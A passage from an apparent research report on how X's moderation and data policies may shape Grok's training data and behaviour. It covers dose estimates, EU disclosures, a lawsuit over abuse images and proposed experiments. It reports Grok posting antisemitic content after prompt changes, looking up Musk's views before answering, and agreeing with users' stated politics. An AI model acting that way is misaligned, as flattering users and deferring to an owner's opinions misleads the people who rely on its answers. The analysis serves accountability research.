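Some developers try to remove propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers blocked websites known for Russian propaganda. They still found a lot of it in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and dropped the topics related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. It may also have removed some Russian-language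 criticism of the war, because a topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from independent reporting.

### How far a platform resembles a state

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and rarely used elsewhere. A platform's owner only partly meets these conditions. The researchers also found signs of a similar effect from public health information about vaccine schedules, so the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda.

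The Chinese government gives many newspapers the same text to print, whereas a moderation rule only affects which posts stay up. Users who are newly allowed to express an opinion will use their own words. Deleting an opinion is closer to the censorship of Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. A platform's own text, such as a warning label under thousands of posts, may be the most uniform text on the site, but corpus builders often remove repeated lines.

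Chinese newspapers have to print the scripts they receive, and the government can censor other sites that contradict them. X has less control over what appears elsewhere on the web, because it can't make a newspaper reprint a post or stop Reddit users from disagreeing with it.

Posts spread through news articles and other forums, but none of the studies here measured how much of a corpus they reach that way. Researchers could search a corpus for known posts, but the method used for state media would miss many of them. A post of 20 words has 16 runs of five words, and a page of 1,000 words has 996. If the page quotes the whole post and no run repeats, their similarity is only $\sqrt{16/996}\approx 0.13$, below the cut-off of 0.2. Measuring the share of the post's runs that appear on the page would work better.

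**Share of the corpus.** A large platform can meet this condition. Reddit supplied about 2.9 percent of Dolma's tokens, while 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. But a rule change affects only a small part of a platform's posts, and most Reddit posts are in English, a language with plenty of other training text. A platform would probably have more influence in a language with few other websites, or on a subject rarely discussed elsewhere.

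### Overall dose and dose on one topic

The match rates in CulturaX show why the overall dose can be misleading. Let $d$ be the share of a corpus made up of some kind of text, such as scripted news. Let $f$ be the share of the whole corpus that concerns a topic, and $g$ the share of the scripted news that does. By Bayes' rule, the dose on that topic is

$$d_{\text{topic}}=d\times\frac{g}{f}.$$

The ratio $g/f$ measures how concentrated the text is on the topic. For political names in CulturaX it ranged from $3.28/1.64=2$ to $23.98/1.64\approx 15$.

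The earlier Reddit example, with its overall rise of 0.058 percentage points, assumed a concentration of 100 for a single subject. These are the results with the measured ratios instead, using the earlier estimate that each percentage point of toxic text raises a base model's ToxiGen score by 0.81:

| Concentration | Rise in toxic share on the topic | Rise in base model's score on the topic |
|---|---|---|
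| 1 (no concentration) | 0.06 points | 0.05 |
| 2 (lowest for a political name) | 0.12 points | 0.09 |
| 15 (highest for a political name) | 0.85 points | 0.7 |
| 100 (earlier assumption) | 5.8 points | 4.7 |

A concentration of 15 makes the effect much smaller than the earlier example suggested. Abuse on a platform could be more or less concentrated than Chinese state media, but no study here measured it. The concentration can't exceed $1/f$ because $g$ can't exceed 1, so a topic that makes up 5 percent of a corpus can have a concentration of at most 20. Only narrow topics can reach 100. A rule about one small group could therefore have a much larger effect on its topic than a rule about politics in general.

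A broad test could easily miss such an effect. If only 1 percent of the questions in the GPT-3.5 comparison had been about China, the research assistants would have judged the Chinese answer more favourable 53.0 percent of the time overall, almost the same as the 52.8 percent for other subjects.

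## When the platform's owner also trains the model

A joint owner, meaning a company that controls both a platform and a model trained on its data, decides how the platform is moderated and how the model is trained on the resulting text. Meta is a joint owner, and SpaceX became one in February 2026, when it acquired X and Grok together. The Chinese government, by contrast, influences some of the text that American chatbots learn from but doesn't decide how their developers train on it.

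A company that owns both the platform and the model has every post from the moment a user submits it, including posts that moderators later delete. It also has records that outsiders rarely see, such as users' reports and moderators' decisions. It can choose how much of the training data comes from the platform, and it can forbid rivals to use the posts. The same executives can set the rules for both the platform and the chatbot, so the two sets of rules may change together.

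### Moderators' labels as a filter

Joint ownership could also make a model less abusive. Perspective scores a short text on its own, whereas a platform has records of who reported a post, what else the account wrote and what a moderator decided. In its *California Terms of Service Report*, X describes using machine learning models for text and images to find posts that break its rules. X could use the same systems to filter Grok's training data. It could also label restricted posts in the training text, much as Li and colleagues did with toxicity labels in their tests.

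An owner has commercial reasons to filter. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) warns that laws on its AI products and on X could lead to penalties or lost customers. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, short popular posts damaged models' reasoning, which suggests that careless use of X's text could also make Grok less capable. But some customers may want a ruder chatbot, and X's help page introducing Grok advertises its "rebellious streak".

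Better filtering also depends on whether the labels still cover posts that a new rule permits. Suppose again that a looser rule raises the toxic share of a platform's text from 2 to 4 percent. The table uses the earlier formula for filters, with invented values for how likely toxic text is to get into the corpus compared with other text:

| Who builds the corpus | Toxic share of the platform's text in the corpus, before | After |
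|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no filter | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Outsider whose classifier makes toxic text a quarter as likely to get in | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Owner whose labels make it a tenth as likely | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| The same owner, if moderators stop labelling the newly permitted posts | 0.2% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the toxic share rises by 2 percentage points, as much as with no filter. An owner that relies on its moderators' labels therefore gets a cleaner corpus than an outsider does, but a change in its rules can have a larger effect on that corpus. A separate filter for training data would avoid this.

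### How X's posts became Grok's training data

X's privacy policy has allowed AI training on public posts since 2023, according to iAfrica. Thurrott reported that in July 2024 X still stated on its support page that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", although X was by then using public posts for later stages of training. If that statement was accurate, X's posts could have reached the base models behind the earliest versions of Grok only through other websites that quoted them.

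The setting that permits this training was on by default, and X had not announced it, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*. Users discovered it that July. X told Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, that it had let users opt out since July 16. The commissioner concluded that this satisfied Swiss law.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court on August 6, 2024, arguing that training Grok on the posts of users in the European Union broke EU privacy law. The later dates come from *Grok privacy*, a guide by the privacy software company Anonyome. X suspended the training on August 8. In September it agreed to permanently stop using the public posts that EU users had made between May and August 2024. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X's earlier use of the data had been lawful.

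X added more explicit language on AI training to its terms, effective November 15, 2024 (X, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2024). The new policy also let outside "collaborators" train models on users' data, according to Morris (*Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, 2024).

xAI, which Musk founded to build Grok, bought X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026 (Manuel, 2026, *SpaceX Files Its S-1*). xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Musk held 84.3 percent of the company's votes, enough to control both X's rules and Grok's training.

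On June 4, 2025, about ten weeks after xAI bought X, the platform changed its developer terms to forbid outside developers from training large models on its content. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts and perhaps sell access to chosen partners. Duong (2025) reports in *X forbids displaying content on the web* that in October 2025 X also banned developers from embedding its posts in frames on other websites.

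If developers obey these terms, X's moderation will increasingly affect Grok more than it affects other companies' models. However, those companies still have access to older copies of X posts and to posts quoted in news articles.

SpaceX presents X's data to investors as an advantage. Its stock market filing, quoted by Social Media Today, describes Grok as having "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows" through X. That phrase may refer mainly to live search, so it is poor evidence of how much X data is used to train Grok.

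### What the EU summaries disclose

Until 2026 outsiders knew very little about Grok's training data. The *xAI Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave xAI zero on all 20 indicators about training data. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form.

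xAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) on July 8. On August 12 the company published a revised version with the same title, under the name SpaceXAI (2026). The revision also covers Grok 4.6, which the company made by giving Grok 4.5 more post-training.

| | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Social media text in pretraining | "Social media posts" | "X social media posts" |
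| Images and video | From social media | From X |
| Sites that supplied the most crawled content | Research, patent, legal, document-sharing and community sites | "May" include content-sharing services such as X |
| X users who opted out | Excluded | Excluded |
| Models that generated synthetic training data | Grok | Own models, including Grok 4.3 |
| X's share of the corpus | Not given | Not given |
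| Posts that X removed or demoted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both versions describe the pretraining of the same model, so the new wording probably reflects fuller disclosure rather than a change in the data. It confirms that pretraining now includes X's posts, which it did not in the company's 2024 account.

The August version lists X among crawled websites, but the platform can also send posts to the AI company directly. According to its help page, X may share public posts, profiles and engagement data, such as reposts. A direct feed could include posts that moderators delete before a crawler arrives, while demoted posts could be included through either the feed or the crawl. The AI company states that it filtered the data "for quality and safety", which could exclude many of the deleted and demoted posts, but it doesn't describe the criteria.

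Opt-outs may also affect the corpus. If Musk's critics opt out more often than his admirers do, Grok will train on text more favorable to him than X as a whole, even if moderators treat both groups alike.

### How much text X could supply

X's share of the corpus is unknown, but its posting volume gives an idea of what would be possible. Social Media Today takes a figure of about 350 million posts a day from SpaceX's filing. In 2023 X reported 500 million, of which 200 million were original posts or replies and the rest quotes and reposts. If the proportions are the same now, users write about 140 million original posts and replies a day. At an assumed 30 tokens each, that makes

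$$140\text{ million}\times 30\times 365\approx 1.5\text{ trillion tokens a year},$$

about 17 times as much as all the Reddit text in Dolma.

Grok 4.5's training text is listed on the form in the category above 10 trillion tokens, which has no upper limit. A year of X's posts would make up about 15 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus and 5 percent of a 30-trillion-token one. If a looser rule raised the toxic share of X's text by 2 percentage points, the toxic share of the whole corpus would rise by 0.3 points for the smaller corpus or 0.1 for the larger, compared with 0.058 in the Reddit example. At the rate estimated from the 4chan experiment, the base model's ToxiGen score would rise by about 0.25 or 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 100.

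X's rules would therefore have little effect on general toxicity before post-training, even if X posts made up a much larger share of the training data than Reddit's did. Removing spam, duplicates and low-quality posts would reduce that share further, while using several years of posts would increase it. The order of training could matter more. According to both summaries, the company keeps refining the model on new data after June 2026. If these data include recent X posts, the model is trained on those posts late, when bad examples had their most lasting effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

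### Meta and Google

Meta acknowledged in September 2024 that it had trained its AI on public Facebook posts, according to Fortune (2024). PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads could not opt out if they posted publicly. The training data can also include information about people without accounts, for instance when a user names someone in a public photo caption.

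The lack of an opt-out removes the kind of self-selection that may affect Grok, except that users can still make their posts private. It also makes public posts newly permitted by Meta's looser January 2025 rules available for training.

Meta's EU summary contains no more information about moderation than Grok's. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the forms that developers have filed. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each reported using all six kinds of source on the form, including user data and crawled pages. OpenAI doesn't own a platform like Facebook or X, so these answers don't distinguish developers that own a social platform from those that don't. The size categories are no more informative, since Meta's Muse Spark and Grok 4.5 share the top category with an open model that has only 3 billion parameters.

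Google could be in a similar position, because it owns YouTube and trains the Gemini models. But Google answered only three of the six questions about sources in its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, and Maynard warns against reading a blank as a "no". Even complete answers to all six would not show how many YouTube transcripts or comments Google used, or whether it excluded those from videos it had taken down.

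### A lawsuit over images in Grok's training data

On August 26, 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI in a federal court in California. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new ones. According to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, the original images have circulated for about 20 years. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found AI-generated images of her on X through digital fingerprints, which child protection groups use to track known material. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that she wants damages and the destruction of any illegal material the company holds.

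Neither xAI nor SpaceX responded to reporters' questions about the suit. In January, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, but he was referring to Grok's output, not its training data. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) cites a separate court filing in which xAI said it had made more than 73,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children in 2026. These reports suggest that the company can detect a lot of illegal material, but they don't show whether it keeps it out of training.

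Part of the argument in the complaint is that the company's terms allow it to train on anything users post publicly on X, but permission to use a post is weak evidence that the company used it. An AI-generated image of the plaintiff doesn't prove the claim either, because a user could have uploaded an old image and asked Grok to alter it. A fingerprint match might favour that explanation, since an altered copy usually resembles its original more closely than a newly generated image would.

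A better test would compare the company's stored training images with the fingerprints of known abuse material. SpaceXAI's August summary describes screening for illegal content with "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers" but does not mention fingerprints. An earlier suit, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, alleges that xAI does not use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive content from its training data.

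If the allegation is true, it illustrates a danger of a joint owner's early access, because deleting the images from X would not have removed them from the training data. The complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, also argues that taking down images Grok generated doesn't end the harm if a later model has learned from them.

### Grok's replies as training data

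The complaint's point about output also applies to ordinary text. X users can ask Grok a question under a post, and it replies publicly. According to the help page, X may share users' "interactions, inputs and results" with the AI company for training unless they opt out. X's licence terms also cover such outputs, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies. A later version of Grok could therefore learn from an earlier version's replies. Even if moderators delete a public reply, the record of the conversation may still be available for training.

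A simple model shows when this loop would matter. Let $h$ be the share of human posts on some topic that take a particular side, and $x_n$ the share of Grok's posts that do so in version $n$. Let $\lambda$ be Grok's share of all the posts on that topic that enter training. Let $a$ be the ratio of a model's one-sidedness to that of its training text. Then

$$x_{n+1}=a\left[(1-\lambda)h+\lambda x_n\right].$$

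If $a$ is 1, each version of Grok is as one-sided as its training text, and a quirk in one version soon fades. Suppose 20 percent of human posts and 30 percent of Grok's take a given side, and Grok writes a tenth of all posts. The next version takes that side 21 percent of the time, and the one after that 20.1 percent.

If post-training pushes Grok towards that side, so that $a$ is 1.5, the result depends on how much Grok writes:

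| Grok's share of posts on the topic | Share of Grok's posts that eventually take the side |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 60% |

The loop therefore adds little unless Grok writes a large part of its later training data. That seems unlikely for X as a whole, but it could happen on a narrow topic that people often ask Grok about. There seems to be no public figure for Grok's share of posts.

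Repeated training on a model's own output can also remove rare material, an effect researchers call model collapse. If a model expresses an unusual opinion once in every 1,000 posts, a sample of 1,000 of its posts has a 37 percent chance of missing that opinion. If it does, a successor trained only on that sample would have no examples of the opinion to learn from. X's users write so much new text every day that a complete collapse is unlikely, as long as the company keeps including that text in the training data.

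Training on model-generated text isn't always harmful, and its content seems to matter more than its origin. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, training on model-written stories about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices. SpaceXAI also reports using generated examples for safety training. A developer can check such examples before using them, but it is harder to check millions of replies to users.

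That result also suggests that people's comments about Grok could influence it. X is full of posts that praise, mock or quote the chatbot, and they describe how an AI called Grok behaves. If xAI trains later versions on them, X could slightly affect what the model learns about itself by hiding or promoting criticism of Grok.

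## Telling training data apart from other causes in Grok's behaviour

Grok looks like the obvious proof that a platform's rules carry over into a model, since X loosened its rules and its chatbot later praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, wrote that Grok's training probably played a role. That is plausible, but pretraining data is only one of at least five possible causes of any answer Grok gives:

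| Possible cause | How fast it can change | How to single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Weeks to months | Train models that differ only in their data |
| Post-training, including answers that human tutors write or rank | Days to weeks | Compare the base model with the assistant made from it |
| System prompt and the code around the model | Minutes | Ask the same model the same questions under each prompt, and with none |
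| Live search | Minutes | Switch off all search, or only the search of X |
| The conversation so far | With every message | Vary what the user has said and keep the rest fixed |

Outsiders can usually test only the last three, because they don't have the training data and base models behind current versions of Grok. They can also compare two versions under the same prompt and search settings. Any difference must then come from training, but the comparison can't show which stage caused it.

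### The incidents of May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to Neowin. The company said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

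The July incident involved at least two changes. Czopek reports that xAI added a public instruction over the July 4 weekend that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) found that the new instructions also included one to assume some media information was biased, and that users noticed Grok shift to the right.

The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI said an update had brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). One of them told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). xAI said the update also made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones. Grok praised Hitler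 and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI's explanation changed within days. On July 8, its first statement mentioned training and updating the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The later apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Outsiders can't check the code that xAI blamed, but the timing supports the later account.

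A new corpus can't change a model in a few hours. Grok 4.5, a later version, has a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, and training on that much text in 16 hours would mean processing over 170 million tokens a second. A company could suddenly switch to a model it had spent months training, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't by itself rule out a change in the training data. But xAI says it ended the July incident by removing code, which wouldn't undo anything a model had learned from its corpus.

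This doesn't mean the training data contributed nothing. An instruction to be politically incorrect can only draw out things the model is able to write. To find out whether Grok was unusually susceptible, researchers could give the old instructions to another company's model as well. If $T(M,S)$ is the toxicity of model $M$'s answers under prompt $S$, the extra effect on Grok is

$$[T(\text{Grok},S_{1})-T(\text{Grok},S_{0})]-[T(\text{other},S_{1})-T(\text{other},S_{0})],$$

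where $S_1$ is the prompt with the instructions and $S_0$ the prompt without them. A large value would show that something in Grok's training made the instructions more dangerous. It could be the posts from X, but weaker safety training would have the same effect.

### Grok 4 and its owner's posts

xAI launched Grok 4 days after the antisemitic posts, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

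xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on July 15, was that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for what its maker or Musk had said. The opinion came from live search, but the habit of deferring to the owner probably came from training. xAI responded by changing the prompt, which can suppress a habit without removing its cause.

The company also said in the same statement that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and gave that name. Text written by one version of Grok therefore affected the next version within about a week, without any new training. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a later system prompt that instructs Grok to trust its own knowledge about its identity "even if search results are about Grok" and to reject inappropriate earlier posts by Grok.

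These cases show that searching X can affect an answer, but not how much it affects Grok's politics in general. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, measured this by asking models during Japan's 2026 general election which party various invented voters should support. They ran Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with web search only and once with web and X search.

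Adding X changed no party's share of the recommendations by more than 2 percentage points. The largest gain was 1.9 points for Reiwa, a radical-left party, while the governing Liberal Democratic Party lost 1.4 points. The effect was small even though Grok cited X more than any other site.

The effect may be larger than average for voters who express no views. For them, the share of answers recommending the LDP was 49.8 percent without X and 40.7 percent with it. Those figures come from only 216 to 306 answers per model, so chance could explain some of the gap. The result may also be specific to Japan, where X is the most popular social platform and candidates of all parties use it.

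### How Grok's politics looked in 2025

To test the effect of the system prompt, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They used the API, which lets developers connect programs to Grok and supply their own instructions, to apply the prompts xAI had used at different times.

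By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder reports that Grok was more neutral with no added prompt. If the model behind the API stayed the same, the prompts alone caused these differences.

Other audits that summer reached different conclusions about Grok's political leaning. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found that Grok 4 was to the right of its main rivals but still left of centre. DagsHub, which lists the test's 2,500 questions, gives Grok 4's score as 0.685 on a scale where 0.5 is the centre and higher scores are further left. But Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer.

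The two rankings probably differ because they used different judges and different questions. In the Promptfoo test, language models graded one another, while the Free Systems ranking seems to rest on the opinions of ordinary Americans. The choice of questions matters more for Grok than for a cautious model. Promptfoo classed 67.9 percent of Grok's answers as extreme, and answers at both extremes can average out to a moderate score.

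Grok's answers also often contradicted its owner's views. Promptfoo found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested. In November, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended voting for Democrats when given sample ballots. A few ballots are weak evidence, but a model that just reproduced its owner's politics wouldn't behave this way. This is likely partly because much of Grok's training data comes from outside X.

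### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk also blames the training data. In June 2025, after Grok had repeatedly contradicted him in public, he announced that the next version would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). He asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. In a July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that the internet has far more left-wing "bullshit" than right-wing.

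Such a rewrite could have a much larger effect than a moderation rule. A rule change at Reddit could affect only the 2.9 percent of Dolma that comes from Reddit, whereas a rewrite affects the whole corpus, so the same change in the text would have about 35 times the effect. A rewrite would also weaken the link between X's moderation and Grok, because a model would determine the final wording of every post.

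Public evidence about whether xAI carried out the plan is indirect. The company's EU summary lists text from its own models, but developers use generated text for many purposes. The most visible project of this kind is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a panel of language models to judge political neutrality, and even Grok rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. If xAI used a similar process on its corpus, that process may have added bias rather than removing it.

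### Audits of newer versions

By 2026, several audits had placed Grok to the right of other models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the largest. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and analysed about 148,000 texts. Grok was the outlier, differing most on migration, crime and gender.

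The best comparison of versions comes from Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. He wrote scripts for users who reveal their views on abortion in small talk, ask whether it should be legal and then press twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 went through 50 conversations for each type of user in February, and Grok 4.3 did the same in July. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases):

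| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3 tended to agree with both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals but still leaned towards conservatives, though its answers to moderate conservatives were milder than Grok 3's. The scores exclude refusals, which were common in both versions. If refusals are counted as a neutral 5, the averages are 5.10 and 4.72, and the change nearly disappears.

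Timoneda writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, but "not why". He adds that post-training costs much less than pretraining, so a developer can repeat it for each release. That makes post-training the more likely cause, but the two versions of Grok may also have been trained on different corpora.

His experiment also shows that the conversation itself can change Grok's answers. On climate change, where 10 matches the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. An auditor who gives a model some political context could easily mistake this tendency to agree with the user for a fixed opinion.

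Grok 4.3 also came first in a test of neutrality. Vetto, a little-known evaluator, ran long conversations in 54 scenarios and gave Grok 4.3 a pass rate of 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5. This result may be compatible with Timoneda's, because in Timoneda's main experiment Grok declined to take a position in 85 percent of its abortion answers and GPT-5.5 in only 7 percent. A test that gives credit for not taking sides would favour Grok, even if the few opinions it gave were one-sided.

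Before the American elections of November 2026, the research team Convovo asked two models to name a candidate in 479 races, three times each, with search on. The Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 92 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't own a social platform, so a model can develop a strong partisan pattern even if its developer doesn't own one.

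Convovo then switched off search and listed the candidates and their parties in the question. In 441 of the 479 races, Grok refused to answer all three times. Its preference for Republicans might therefore have come from search, or search might only have led it to answer. The test can't show which, partly because the question changed along with the search setting. A better test would keep the wording fixed and compare no search, web search without X, and web search with X.

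Even an API test with no added prompt may not measure the model's behaviour alone. Convovo added no system prompt, but 林承志 reports that each request to Grok still included about 1,240 extra input tokens, which the researchers couldn't read or remove. The tokens may be instructions about politics or just descriptions of the search tools.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could first test which X posts Grok has learned from. With search switched off, they could give Grok the first half of a post that appeared only on X and see whether it completes the rest, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. Posts written after the end of Grok's training data would show how often it succeeds by guessing. If Grok completed posts that X deleted within days more often than that, its training data would include posts that X's moderators had removed. This would show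 that Grok memorised some posts, but not whether they affected its opinions.

To measure the effect of X's rules on a model, researchers would have to train models themselves. They could use small models with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, as in the 4chan experiment. Most of the corpus would be identical, and the rest would be one of these sets of X posts, each with the same number of tokens:

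| Set | Posts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | February to September 2021 | Shows how much a model changes from one year's posts to the next under Twitter's old management |
| B | February to September 2022 | The last full set before Musk bought Twitter |
| C | February to September 2023 | The same months under the new rules |
| D | Set C, but only accounts that also posted in set B, with the same mix of topics | Controls for changes in who was posting and what they discussed |
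| E | Set C without posts that the old rules would have removed | Isolates the newly permitted posts |

The sets start in February to avoid the mass ban of January 2021. Researchers should use copies made a fixed time after each post, perhaps 30 days, so that moderators had the same amount of time to delete each one.

Comparing C with B gives the total change, which includes the effects of news and elections. Subtracting the change from A to B removes the usual difference between one year and the next, as long as that difference is stable. If $T_A$, $T_B$ and $T_C$ are the average scores of the three groups of models, the estimate is

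$$(T_C-T_B)-(T_B-T_A).$$

Set D shows how much of the change remains among the same people discussing the same subjects. It shouldn't replace set C, because it leaves out suspended accounts that returned only after September 2022, and letting them return was itself a moderation decision. Set E comes closest to the counterfactual in the original claim, but someone has to judge what the old rules would have removed. X's former moderators would judge this better than a language model applying the archived rules, because such models handled reclaimed slurs badly.

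Researchers would then give all the models the same post-training, testing them before and after, without search, on toxicity towards particular groups, political questions and factual knowledge. They should try several realistic shares of posts in the corpus, such as 0.5, 5 and 15 percent. At 30 tokens a post, a 5 percent share requires about 33 million posts for each set, and 15 percent requires 100 million.

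Each version also needs several training runs from different random starting points, called seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two versions is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 on the 100-point ToxiGen scale. The earlier estimates for a 2-point rise in the toxic share of X's text then imply:

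| Effect on the base model | Size | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| General toxicity, X at 5% of the corpus | 0.08 | 625 |
| General toxicity, X at 15% of the corpus | 0.25 | 64 |
| Toxicity on one subject, X at 5%, with the change 15 times as concentrated there | 1.2 | 3 |

Subtracting the change from 2021 to 2022 triples these numbers, because it adds random variation. Looking for a small change in general toxicity would therefore be impractical, but nine runs per version might be enough to detect a change on a single subject. Researchers should choose the subjects before seeing any results. Attacks on transgender people would be a good subject to test, since X dropped its ban on misgendering.

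Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or $1.2\times10^{20}$ for each of these models. A chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 83 hours to train one. Training each of the five versions nine times at one dose would take roughly 3,700 chip-hours, which a well-funded university group could probably afford.

Data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. SpaceX could run the whole experiment with the posts and moderation records it already has. Outsiders would need existing archives of X, and X's developer terms now forbid such training. The public collection of 1 million posts that Xing and colleagues used is large enough to test the procedure but too small to answer the question. It would supply only about 30 million tokens, or 0.15 percent of the experiment's corpus, before being divided by year.
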